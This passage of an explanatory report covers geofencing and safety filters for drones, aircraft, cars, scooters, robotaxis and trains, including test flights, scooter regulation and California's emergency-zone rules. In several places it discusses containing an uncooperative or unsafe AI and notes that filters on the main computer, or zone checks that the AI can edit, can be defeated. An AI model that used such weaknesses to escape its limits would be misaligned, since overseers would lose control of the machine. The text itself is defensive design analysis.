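A gentler method lets the machine keep working near the boundary and changes only the commands that would take it across. Engineers do this with a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive inside the permitted area and zero at its edge. For a geofence, $h$ can be the distance to the boundary. The controller must always satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\kappa h$$

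where $\dot{h}$ is how fast $h$ is changing and $\kappa$ is a constant that the engineers choose. This means that the machine may approach the boundary only at a speed proportional to the distance it has left. With $\kappa$ at 0.5 per second, a robot three metres from the edge may approach it at 1.5 metres per second. At one metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at the edge it is zero.

A safety filter then chooses the permitted command $u$ that is closest to the one the driver or AI wanted:

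$$\min_{u} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{wanted}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\kappa h$$

Suppose the robot is one metre from the edge and the AI commands 1.5 metres per second at 45 degrees to the edge. That is about 1.06 metres per second towards the edge and the same along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the edge to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot gradually turns and runs beside the edge. The filter does this whether the command came from a bug, a hijacker or an unsafe model.

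This simple version assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. Real brakes change speed gradually, so the function usually has to include the closing speed as well as the distance. An aircraft is harder still because it has to roll before it can turn. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) presents functions that account for this. In simulations, the paper's filter kept an aircraft away from other aircraft and inside its boundaries at the same time.

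The filter may also require more than the machine can do. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, a scooter travelling at 7 metres per second would have to brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, but its brakes can reach only 2. Lowering $\kappa$ to 0.29 solves this, but the scooter must then start slowing down 24.5 metres from the edge, twice its braking distance. Molnar and colleagues tuned their controllers to keep commands within reasonable bounds, and acknowledge that capping the commands or relaxing the safety condition instead would lose the formal guarantee.

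### The F-16 flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* deals with the machine's limits by relying on a manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly. The software keeps simulating a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current position and calculates the smallest margin $m$ that the turn would leave to any limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the turn:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{turn}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta m}$$

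Far from the limits, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is one and the turn completely replaces the pilot's input. The constant $\beta$ determines how early the software begins to intervene. The result is much like Edward Lee's Soft Walls, with a proof that the aircraft stays within its limits as long as it behaves like the model.

The researchers tested the system with the US Air Force Test Pilot School from 9 to 20 September 2024, on a modified F-16 called the X-62 VISTA. In five flights, they ran 14 scenarios with geofence, altitude and g-force limits, separately and in combination. The permitted altitude in one test was 18,700 to 22,700 feet. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, including several times in one ten-minute test. In another, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the geofence for about 25 seconds while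 the jet continued to fly parallel to it.

The jet never crossed the geofence, but it exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. Stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

These tests are more relevant to hijacking than most because a determined pilot is a good stand-in for an uncooperative AI. Still, even if the scenarios were independent, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 20 per cent. The filter's commands went through the jet's other flight software, and the tests did not include a false position or a faulty flight computer. The pilot could also switch the filter off, and did so at the end of one test. Andrew Singletary, the lead author, has a commercial interest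 as chief executive of the robot safety company 3Laws.

### A simulated geofence for cars

A car is hard to model near the limit of its tyres' grip. Yu and Scheidegger combined a standard car model with a small neural network that learns to correct the model's errors. Their controller predicts the car's position 0.3 seconds ahead. If the car would get too close to the edge, the controller searches for the smallest change to the steering and braking that would prevent this. If it finds none, it brakes fully.

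Tests of the controller used CARLA, a driving simulator, with an electric Audi and a petrol Lincoln. Of the 655 scenarios, 243 were unsafe. The main score runs from zero to one and falls when the controller misses a danger, intervenes unnecessarily, or intervenes but fails to keep the car inside the geofence.

| Car | Model | Containment score | Unneeded interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi | standard | 0.850 | 7.7% |
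| Audi | best with neural network | 0.935 | 6.6% |
| Lincoln | standard | 0.832 | 4.4% |
| Lincoln | best with neural network | 0.922 | 5.0% |

The neural network helped, but a second model, which used different steering geometry and no learning, scored 0.905 on the Lincoln. Its main drawback was a higher rate of unneeded interventions, at 8.8 per cent.

Steering mattered more than the network. With brakes alone, the Audi's best model scored only about 0.60, probably because a 0.3-second warning leaves too little time to stop. A simpler method that simulated a complete emergency stop with the same model scored 0.79.

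Steering is useful when a car approaches the boundary at a shallow angle. If the tyres grip equally well for braking and turning, turning takes less room at any angle below about 53 degrees. For example, a car approaching at 20 degrees and 10 metres per second, with enough grip to brake or turn at 7 metres per second squared, gets 0.9 metres closer to the edge by turning and 2.4 metres closer by braking. Braking is better when the car is heading straight for the boundary, because it can stop in half the distance it needs to turn parallel to it.

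Even the best score leaves some failures, and the simulation made the task easier by leaving out moving boundaries, traffic and position errors. Yu and Scheidegger plan to test a real car next, in slippery winter conditions.

All of these methods need a model of the machine, and a heavy load or an icy road can make that model inaccurate. They also usually need much more complex software than a cut-off switch does. The larger neural networks in the car study have about 150,000 parameters, whereas a cut-off needs only a distance, a threshold and a relay. If the filter runs on the main computer, a fault or an intruder on that computer can disable it.

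A sensible design therefore uses the filter to handle ordinary approaches to the boundary, with an independent monitor as a backup that can cut the power. The filter prevents most needless stops, and the monitor still works if the filter fails. But the filter has to act before the monitor's threshold, which further reduces the area the machine can use.

### What happens to a machine that stops

A power cut has very different effects on different machines.

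| Machine | Effect of an immediate power cut | Usually better first |
|---|---|---|
| Multicopter drone | Falls on whatever is below | Hover, fly back or land |
| Car | Coasts, then blocks a lane | Brake under control and pull over if there is room |
| Legged robot | May topple | Finish the step, then crouch or sit |
| Robot holding a load | May drop it | Hold still, lower the load, then cut the power |
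| Small wheeled robot | Coasts to a halt or rolls downhill | Brake, then cut the power |

A machine's design can affect whether stopping it is safe. A gripper that needs power to squeeze will let go when the power fails, but a spring can hold a gripper shut without power. Spring-loaded brakes can also lock an arm's joints, though a robot with locked legs may still tip over. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can fall across a boundary its feet never reached, so its buffer has to include its height.

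The best place for a car to stop depends on why it is stopping. A working car nearing the edge of its service area can turn around or look for a parking space. If the car's steering or position fix has failed, driving on to find a better place may be more dangerous than stopping in the lane.

### Staged responses

*On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* describes a two-stage safety design for a drone that produces brief weightlessness. If the drone leaves a cone around its planned path, it abandons the manoeuvre and flies back to the start of the path. A separate termination system cuts the motors only if the drone also leaves the larger critical volume described earlier. A gust of wind would therefore usually end one experiment without destroying the drone.

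A ground vehicle can slow down first, then brake to a halt, and lose power only if it keeps going. Slowing to 3 metres per second cuts the scooter's buffer from 24 metres to about 10. But the power cutoff is there in case slowing and braking fail, so its threshold must allow for the scooter's full speed unless the monitor itself measures the speed.

The last stage can also trigger by mistake. In December 2024 two Amazon delivery drones cut power to their own propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty readings from their lidar (laser distance sensors) caused the software to register a landing. A software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain, and this drone model lacked a backup sensor that the previous one had.

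No geofence was involved, but a monitor that can shut down the motors could fail in the same way. If that happened once in 10,000 flight hours, a company with 100 drones, each flying 500 hours a year, would lose five drones a year to these failures.

The monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for three bad fixes in a row. At one fix per second, this adds two seconds of delay, in which a drone flying at 8 metres per second travels 16 metres. At ten fixes per second, it travels only 1.6 metres during the added delay. A second, different sensor also helps, but designers have to choose between letting either sensor cut the power, which makes false alarms more common, and requiring both to agree, which means one broken sensor can prevent a necessary cut.

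Cutting the power immediately is the worse choice when the machine still responds to gentler commands and the stop would endanger someone. For example, a drone flying over a crowd that drifts a few metres into an empty field should fly back. If the drone doesn't respond to any other command, cutting the power is better when flying on would do more harm than crashing where it is, such as when it is heading for an aircraft on final approach.

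A monitor can take the location into account, but it then loses some of its independence. The delivery robot needs eight seconds to cross a road 12 metres wide. If it loses its position fix halfway, a monitor that cuts the power after two seconds will leave it in the traffic. The company could mark the road as a place where the monitor waits up to eight seconds before acting, but during that time only the main software would control where the robot went.

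## What shared scooters show

For years, scooter rental companies have used geofences that control the motor, in ordinary traffic and with riders who often want to ignore them. Stockholm alone had more than 23,000 shared electric scooters in September 2021. The city tells the companies where people may ride and park. Geofenced zones seem to have improved parking, but the best evidence of fewer injuries comes from citywide speed limits, which don't need a geofence.

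### From the map to the motor

A rental scooter has a satellite receiver, a cellular modem, a small computer and a motor controller, which sets how much current reaches the motor. In early designs, the company kept the zone map on a server. The scooter sent its position to the server, which looked up the zone and sent back a command to slow down or stop. The motor controller then reduced the current.

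The cellular link made geofencing slow. The scooter maker Superpedestrian put the delay at one to five seconds, or up to 30 with a weak signal (Carey, 2020, *One-second geofencing technology approved for use in UK*). At 7 metres per second, a scooter covers 35 metres in five seconds and 210 metres in 30, so a rider could cross a pedestrian square before the geofence took effect.

Superpedestrian stored the map on the scooter instead, and claimed that its scooters reacted within a second of leaving an authorised zone. Lime made the same change. Radcliff, a Lime product manager, writes in *Lime Introduces New Geofencing Technology, Setting Industry Standards For Scooters* that the scooter can check its zone as often as once a second and respond "up to 90% faster", which would cut a ten-second delay to one second.

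Bird worked with the Swiss company u-blox on a module that combines satellite positioning, correction signals and inertial sensors. According to Hammerschmidt's *Precision positioning should improve e-scooter acceptance*, the module locates the scooter to within a few centimetres and stops it on a sidewalk "almost in real-time", whereas systems that store their maps on a server can take more than 15 seconds.

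All of these figures come from companies promoting their own products. The improvement is plausible, since the polygon test itself is quick. But a faster check doesn't make the position more accurate or help with a zone the scooter hasn't received yet.

New zones can take much longer to reach scooters than any command from a server. The City of Stockholm's *Data driven regulation of Micromobility* (2022) describes a trial in which the city published its zones as a digital feed. In most cases, someone at the scooter company, sometimes in another country, still had to enter them by hand, and the city was also sending out emails and static maps. *GeoSence Report on Impact Assessment and Evaluation* (Leonardi, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that Munich tried to send its rules through a dashboard, failed and went back to email. Munich also found it too difficult to check automatically whether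 the companies had installed the rules. A zone around a police operation, if sent this way, would probably be out of date before it reached the scooters.

### Three scooters at one border

Lime lists several kinds of zone. In a low-speed zone, the scooter lowers its top speed. In a no-ride zone, which is a stay-out zone, it stops and the rider has to walk it out. A no-parking zone may only warn the rider of a possible fine, without affecting the motor. In a "no locking" zone, the rider can't end the rental in the app.

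Scooter companies don't always apply the same limits in the same place. Beverly Hills banned scooters in July 2018. A year later, a rider arriving from Los Angeles at 15 miles per hour would slow to 5 on a Jump scooter, stop on a Bird and continue at 15 on a Lime, according to CarSifu's *Did your rented e-scooter suddenly shut down?* (2019). None of the three companies let the rider end the trip there.

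The border was the same for all three, so the difference was mainly in how each company had programmed its scooters. Cities and companies negotiated these responses in private and kept changing them, and riders could not easily find out what would happen. In nearby Santa Monica, a tourist's scooter lost power while heading downhill towards the pier. Lime kept staff there to explain the zone and move the dozens of scooters that frustrated riders had abandoned. A city that requires a geofence therefore also needs to specify and test what scooters must do at the boundary.

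### Slow zones on narrow streets

Stockholm asked companies to limit scooters to 6 kilometres per hour in its busiest pedestrian areas. The first such zone covered Drottninggatan, a pedestrian street that other streets cross. Riders who came to a crossing at normal speed slowed abruptly in the middle of it, and there were some incidents. The city split the zone into several pieces, with gaps at the crossings. This made crossing safer but let scooters go faster where they met pedestrians.

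On another street, Götgatspuckeln, some scooters kept going at full speed inside the zone because of position errors, typically 5 to 10 metres and sometimes 20. The city widened the zone to cover the buildings on both sides, which did no harm because people don't ride scooters there.

Neither solution works for a sidewalk beside a bike lane. A wide zone also slows scooters in the bike lane, as happened in Stockholm, again with abrupt braking. A narrow zone misses many of the scooters on the sidewalk. The City of Stockholm recommended keeping slow zones away from bike lanes until positioning improved.

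*Helsinki e-scooter trial pinpoints risk beyond crash data* (Thorpe, 2025) reports that position errors affected riders in cycle lanes next to slow zones in Helsinki in 2025. Sensors on 40 shared scooters recorded about 2,500 trips. About 10 per cent of unusual riding events, such as harsh braking and swerving, happened inside the slow zones, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the riding took place there.

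Some zones did change riders' behavior. At Hornsbergs strand, a popular waterfront in Stockholm, young people were riding scooters off the quay into the water and posting the videos. A slow zone combined with a parking ban reduced both this and aggressive riding, but many of the parked scooters ended up just outside the boundary instead.

### Parking by permission

Before it used parking geofences, Stockholm tried to persuade riders to park at one of more than 500 recommended spots, most of them visible only in the apps. Fewer than 5 per cent of trips ended at one, even though two companies offered a reward of 5 kronor, roughly half a US dollar.

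Munich marked out 43 scooter parking areas in its old town, on the street and in the apps, and banned scooter parking in the rest of the old town. Customers of the rental company Voi could end a ride only when the scooter's position was inside a parking area and they had scanned a nearby building with their phone's camera. The rule worked as a permission signal, because if there was no valid position, the rental continued. The camera gave Voi a second source of position.

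Complaints in the city centre fell, and the city kept 40 of the 43 areas. The council then approved an expansion to as many as 675 across Munich. Leonardi and colleagues could not quantify any gain in road safety or separate the effect of the geofences from that of the new signs and road markings, which were introduced at the same time. A better test began in October 2023, when the city added geofences to 30 parking areas it had already marked on the street, but the evaluation was still unfinished in mid-2024.

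The improvement came with some inconvenience for riders. Graupner, Müller and colleagues surveyed Munich riders in spring 2023 for *Impact assessment and user acceptance of geofencing-supported parking regulations for e-scooters*. More than a third had trouble quickly finding a parking area near their destination. Some said the apps displayed the areas inconsistently, or the system didn't recognise that they were in one. Only 346 of the roughly 96,000 people invited completed the survey, so it is better evidence of what problems riders had than of how common those problems were.

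Munich's results suggest that refusing to end a rental works better than recommending parking spots and offering a small reward, as Stockholm did. The comparison is loose, though, because many of Stockholm's spots were hard to find and the city concluded that it had too few.

### Speed caps and injuries

A citywide speed cap is much simpler to enforce than a slow zone because the motor controller doesn't need a position fix, a map or a cellular link. Evidence that a cap reduces injuries is therefore not evidence that geofences do. The table compares three cities.

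| City | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, all hours | Lower caps day and night, no rentals on weekend nights | 19 injuries per 100,000 rides | 9 |
| Helsinki, 5 am to midnight | Cap cut from 25 to 20 km/h | 13 injuries per 100,000 rides | 8 |
| Tampere, summer | 15 km/h cap from midnight to 6 am | 17.8 injuries per 100,000 rides | 17.3 |
| San Diego | Geofenced speed limits and no-ride zones | 9 patients a month (median) | 5 |

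The Helsinki figures come from *Speed and Nighttime Usage Restrictions* (Pakarinen, Kobylin and colleagues, 2023), which compared hospital records for January to August 2021 with those for the same months of 2022. The daytime figures are the most informative because the lower speed cap was the only restriction in those hours. Lowering the cap from 25 to 20 kilometres per hour reduces the energy of a crash at top speed by 36 per cent, so a substantial effect is plausible.

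Part of the improvement may have other causes. The average ride shortened from about 2.1 kilometres to 1.7, so injuries fell by half per ride but by only 40 per cent per kilometre. The typical number of scooters on the street also roughly tripled, and the newer ones may have been safer.

*Electric Scooter and Electric Bicycle Injuries in Children and Adolescents*, a research review, calls the link to the restrictions provisional because nobody controlled for fleet size, season, enforcement or other measures. The objection about fleet size is stronger than the one about season, which is fairly weak because the study compared the same months and adjusted for the weather.

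*Association of Nighttime Speed Limits and Electric Scooter–Related Injuries* (Liukkonen, Aarnikko and colleagues, 2023) found almost no change in injuries per ride in Tampere, another Finnish city, between the summers of 2021 and 2022, when the city lowered only the night-time speed cap. This helps to rule out a general trend towards safer riding. It also suggests that slowing scooters at night is not enough to reduce total injuries by much. Helsinki also banned rentals on Friday and Saturday nights.

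San Diego is the only one of the three that used zones, and its evidence is the weakest. The city introduced them in February 2020, a month before the pandemic lockdown. *From Peril to Protection* (Black, Santorelli and colleagues, 2025) found that the fall in patients was no longer statistically significant when the lockdown months were left out. The researchers had no count of rides, so they could not tell whether riding had become safer or less common. The median fell again, to two patients a month, after the city added more rules in February 2022. Those rules banned sidewalk riding and passengers, created parking areas and limited the number of companies, so the later fall is little evidence about geofencing.

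Industry figures don't separate the effects of the two measures either. Streetsblog California's *E-bikes and scooters are getting even safer in Europe* (2026) describes a report based on operators' own data, in which injuries per kilometre on shared scooters fell by about 20 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The report attributes the fall to speed caps, geofencing and regular maintenance together. *A geofencing-based methodology for speed limit regulation and user safety* (Caggiani, Camporeale and colleagues, 2025) uses crash records and riding patterns to choose where to put slow zones in the Italian city of Bari, but does not measure whether such zones prevent injuries.

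### How riders respond to a cap

A scooter's speed cap may also affect where people ride it. Cicchino, Chaudhary and Solomon (2024), in *How are e-scooter speed limiter settings associated with user behavior?*, observed 2,004 riders in Washington, where shared scooters were capped at 10 miles per hour, and Austin, where the cap was 20. Where there was no bike lane, Washington's riders were 51 per cent more likely than Austin's to use the sidewalk, after adjustment for differences between the places and the riders. Where there was a bike lane, more than 80 per cent of riders in each city used it.

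The cap still reduced fast riding among pedestrians. On sidewalks, 41 per cent of Austin's riders went at 10 miles per hour or more, compared with 17 per cent in Washington. As a rough illustration, the amount of riding that would put 100 people on Austin's sidewalks would put 151 on Washington's, but only about 26 of them would be going that fast, compared with 41 in Austin.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, did the study. In the institute's release, *Low caps on e-scooter speeds encourage sidewalk riding*, Cicchino calls the result a trade-off, because sidewalk riders are in less danger from cars but may come into conflict with pedestrians. The study compared only two cities, so some of the difference may also be due to local habits or streets that the adjustment didn't capture.

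An accurate geofence could avoid this trade-off by slowing scooters only on the sidewalk, which would remove much of the reason to ride there. This is the best argument for zones over caps, but it depends on more precise positioning than Stockholm's scooters had.

### Rules in 2026

Regulators increasingly hold the rental company responsible. In October 2026 Washington's transport department issued final rules for fining companies that break its shared-scooter regulations, according to the department's statement in *DDOT Announces New Regulations to Strengthen Shared Micromobility Safety* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). Euronews' *Germany puts the squeeze on Lime and Bolt* (2026) reports tougher liability rules in Germany.

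Stockholm made permits compulsory in 2022 and set a limit of 12,000 scooters across all companies. It chose among companies partly by whether they made it impossible to park in a no-parking zone. But the scooters' own location data was too inaccurate for the city to rely on when fining people for parking near the edge of a zone, so it still needed parking officers.

England's rental scooter trials were supposed to last about a year, but the government has extended them five times, to May 2028, according to the Department for Transport's *Second national evaluation rental e-scooter trials research protocol*, which reports 18 live trials. London's trial entered its third phase in 2026 with Voi and Lime, as Musa (2026) reports in *London’s e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending*. Local speed caps ranged from 10 to 15.5 miles per hour in 2023, with slower zones in some areas,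 according to the road safety group PACTS (2023).

An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 sets age requirements, speed limits and rules on where people may ride electric bikes and scooters (Szalinski, 2026, *Putting on the brakes*). A rental company can program such limits into its fleet, but police will mostly have to enforce them on privately owned scooters. Stockholm's zones likewise did not affect private scooters or companies that refused to cooperate.

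### What carries over to robots

A company that runs delivery robots is in much the same position as a scooter company. It owns the machines, can update all of them and has a permit or a reputation to lose. A city can therefore make geofencing a condition of operating and fine the company when the geofencing fails. This approach gives a city much less control over robots that people buy for themselves.

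A scooter rider is in a similar position to an AI driving a robot. Both steer the machine and may want to cross the boundary, but the rider normally can't edit the zone map or reprogram the motor controller. Scooters therefore offer some evidence that a limit can hold against whoever is steering, as long as they can't alter the limit itself. But the zone check is ordinary software, so the evidence doesn't extend to an AI or an intruder that can change it.

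Riders also adapt to limits by moving to the sidewalk or parking just beyond the boundary. Route-planning software that tries to minimise delivery time could similarly avoid a slow zone by taking a narrow alley next to it. A company should therefore look for new risks outside a zone as well as improvements inside it.

The scooter's rider can also make up for the geofence's mistakes. If a position error slows the scooter in a bike lane, the rider can steer to the side, and if the motor cuts out on a hill, the rider can brake. A delivery robot has nobody on board to do this, so the same error could leave it blocking the lane until someone arrives.

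Finally, cutting a scooter's motor is usually a mild measure, and it doesn't fully contain the scooter, which keeps rolling. A determined rider can coast downhill through a no-ride zone or push the scooter across it. Cutting the motor is enough for a pier or a pedestrian street, where the aim is to make riding inconvenient, but not for keeping a robot off a railway crossing.

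## What road vehicles and trains show

Scooter companies can tolerate an imprecise boundary because a scooter is light and fairly slow. Trucks, robotaxis and trains can kill many people at once, so governments have taken more interest in who sets their limits and whether the driver can override them. On the roads, most of these limits are advisory or part of the vehicle's own driving software. Railways enforce their limits with brakes that apply whether or not the driver agrees.

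### Sweden after the Stockholm truck attack

In April 2017 a man drove a hijacked truck down Drottninggatan, a pedestrian street in Stockholm, and killed five people. The Swedish government then told its Transport Administration to demonstrate geofencing in cities, according to CLOSER's *New Research and Innovation Programme for Geofencing*. CLOSER, a Swedish transport research platform, ran the project with Volvo, Scania and the cities of Stockholm and Gothenburg. *Sweden's solution to vehicle rampage attacks* (Davies, 2018) described the aim as using GPS to limit vehicles' speed in some areas and keep them out of others.

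A limit like this could save lives, because a truck held to 15 kilometres per hour has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 60, and many people could outrun it. But the limit only works if the attacker steals a truck that has the equipment. If one truck in ten has it, an attacker who knows about the system can steal one without it.

The everyday uses were much milder. Some buses in Gothenburg slowed down automatically in certain zones, and hybrid buses switched to electric power there. In Stockholm, a hybrid truck did the same on night deliveries to keep the noise down. Another Swedish pilot set a limit of 50 kilometres per hour around several bridges, but this would not hinder someone who wanted to drive into a crowd. Scania's trucks kept to the limit automatically unless the driver pushed the accelerator to the floor, and Volvo's trucks only displayed a warning.

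Gothenburg also tested speed assistance near schools, in 20 vehicles that provided transport services for the city. Hansen, Graupner and colleagues (2026), in *Geofencing to Accelerate Digital Transitions in Cities*, report that the system sometimes suggested the wrong speed where a road inside a zone ran close to one outside it. These errors were rare, but they made drivers trust the system less. The paper has no figure for how much the vehicles' speeds changed, so the trial is better evidence of the technology's faults than of its benefits.

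Hansen and colleagues concluded that the technology was not ready for cities to buy on a large scale. Few new cars had suitable geofencing, and adding it to older ones was expensive and could cause trouble with insurance and warranties. The national programme ended in 2022. VTI's *Successful results in trials with geofencing in Enköping* (2024) describes a later test of speed zones in a smaller Swedish city. Christian Howard, who worked on the test, remained optimistic afterwards but said that today's technology "has its limitations". The programme began after a terrorist attack but ended up mainly helping willing drivers keep to the speed limit.

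### Intelligent speed assistance

Since July 2024, the European Union has required a similar kind of help, called intelligent speed assistance, in every new car sold there. The system finds the local speed limit from a camera, a digital map or both, and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or an automatic reduction in engine power. The driver can override all of these by pressing the pedal harder, and can switch the system off until the next time the car starts.

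One reason for the override is that the system makes mistakes. To pass the approval test, it has to get the speed limit right for at least 90 per cent of the distance driven. A car that barely met this standard could have the wrong limit for 1,200 of the 12,000 kilometres it drove in a year. If the system mistook a motorway for a neighbouring street with a 30 km/h limit, a limiter without an override could cause a crash.

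Speed limiters can work well when drivers have reason to leave them on. New York City fitted them to 50 of its own vehicles in 2022, and reported that the vehicles stayed within the set limits 99 per cent of the time and that hard braking fell by 36 per cent. The drivers were city employees who knew their employer could check on them, whereas most private drivers have nobody checking.

Some American states now require stricter limiters for drivers known to ignore speed limits. Since July 2026 judges in Virginia have been able to order them for drivers convicted of certain reckless driving offences. Washington State will start a similar programme in 2029, with a few overrides a month for emergencies. These devices resemble the alcohol interlocks that courts order for drunk drivers. Tampering with them is an offence, but an offender can still borrow another car. The limiters are a closer precedent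 for an uncooperative robot than the European system is, because the driver may want to defeat them.

### Robotaxi service areas

A robotaxi has no driver to override its limits. Its service area is a stay-in zone and part of what regulators call its operational design domain, the full set of places and conditions in which it may drive itself. California's current deployment rules, contained in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require the company to describe this domain and certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" it.

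The company can comply with this rule entirely in software, even though the rule sounds like hardware enforcement. The route-planning program normally uses only streets inside the approved area, and if the car can't continue, the program searches for a place to pull over. The rule does not require a separate monitor, so an intruder who took over the driving software could drive the car out of the area.

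Robotaxis can locate themselves more accurately than scooters near the edge of a zone because they can match laser scans to a detailed map, so errors of 10 or 20 metres should be rare.

Enlarging the area where robotaxis may operate can take months. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a large expansion for the robotaxi company Waymo on 21 November 2025. Until then, its cars were mostly limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. The commission's decision letter, CPUC (2026), is dated 14 August 2026, nearly nine months after the DMV's approval.

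The area can shrink much faster. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. They were about to return at the end of July, according to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

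The update did not solve the problem. Three Waymos later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused its freeway service in other states.

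All of these cars were inside their service area. A work zone is a temporary stay-out zone, and the cars either had no record of it or did not follow the cones and signs. Yu and Scheidegger mention a research system in which a radio message directed a self-driving car around a construction site. If road crews sent such messages reliably, a car would not have to recognise every closure by camera. Until then, the DMV has replaced many small boundaries that the cars could not keep to with one large boundary that their route planners can follow. This makes journeys longer and puts more robotaxis on city streets.

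### Emergency geofencing messages

California also lets emergency officials draw a boundary by sending an emergency geofencing message. The message names a place, for instance by address or intersection, and instructs driverless vehicles to leave or avoid it. The company has two minutes after receiving the message to send that instruction to its fleet, according to the statute as published by FindLaw. The message must state how long the zone will last, and officials can extend it.

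The same law requires companies to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The two minutes cover only sending the order. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour can drive 1.3 kilometres in that time, and a car already inside the zone then still has to find a way out. An earlier draft from the California DMV (2025) was stricter and would have prohibited driverless vehicles from operating in the zone until the agency that issued the message allowed them back. After objections that this went beyond the statute, the DMV changed the definition to an area that the company must tell its fleet to leave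 or avoid, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states flatly that vehicles may not enter the zone and that any already inside must leave. But a company whose cars are stuck in traffic could argue that it met its legal duty when it sent the order. The practical difference may be small, because the DMV can still restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter the zone.

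San Francisco had that kind of traffic on 4 July, three days after the rules took effect. More than 100,000 people came for the fireworks, and dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for police and firefighters reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

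It is unclear whether anyone sent an emergency geofencing message that night, so the incident is a poor test of the two-minute rule. It does show the rule's main weakness, which is that an order to leave achieves little once the streets are full. Someone then has to move each car by hand. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a Dallas County deputy constable had to move an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion.

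For October's Fleet Week, San Francisco set a boundary in advance that kept Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of the whole Presidio and much of the waterfront. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the city had never done this for Fleet Week, though it was common at other large events. Setting a zone days ahead gives the cars time to stay away and staff time to check the map, but this is only possible for planned events such as fireworks and parades, not for emergencies such as gas explosions.

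### Who answers for a wrong boundary

These boundaries differ in who draws them and how quickly they can change.

| Boundary | Who draws it | How fast it changes | Who mainly answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit in a European car | Road authority, copied by a map company | Days to months on the map | Driver |
| Robotaxi service area | Company, with regulators' approval | Months to grow, as little as a day to shrink | Company |
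| Zone for a planned event | City | Days or weeks | Unclear |
| Emergency zone | Emergency official | Two minutes to send the order | Official for the outline, company for sending it |

A service area should shrink faster than it grows, because a mistaken expansion can endanger people, while a mistaken restriction is usually only inconvenient. But a mistaken restriction can also be dangerous. If a dispatcher types the wrong street in an emergency message, robotaxis may leave a quiet block and keep driving through the fire scene. The company has still complied with the law, and the statute on emergency messages contains no penalty for a wrong address.

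A false message could do similar harm. The law gives a company up to 30 business days to set up the exchange with an agency that wants to send messages, which is enough time to agree on passwords or signed messages. Once the system is running, two minutes leaves little time to check a suspicious request by telephone. A company can reduce the risk by obeying first and checking afterwards, since avoiding a few streets for ten minutes causes little disruption. It should still wait for a second confirmation before acting on a message that reopens an area.

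Penalties give companies a reason to do their part correctly. California's *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law) lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company can contest the notice, which creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a city supervisor proposed fines in July for companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations. As with rental scooters, holding the company responsible makes sense because it can fix an error across its whole fleet. Cities have less control under voluntary agreements because, as Hansen and colleagues note, they can't guarantee that a company will comply.

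### Automatic train protection

Railways have the best precedent for a boundary enforced on whoever is driving. Automatic train protection gives a train permission to travel to a certain point and stops it if it is about to go further. In ETCS, Europe's standard system, this permission is called a movement authority, and it reaches the train through transponders between the rails or, on more modern lines, by radio from a control centre. It is like the permission signal that keeps a robot mower running, but it also specifies exactly where the permission ends.

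A computer on the train continually calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If $d$ is the remaining distance, $a$ the braking rate and $t$ the delay before the brakes work, that speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(at)^2 + 2ad} - at$$

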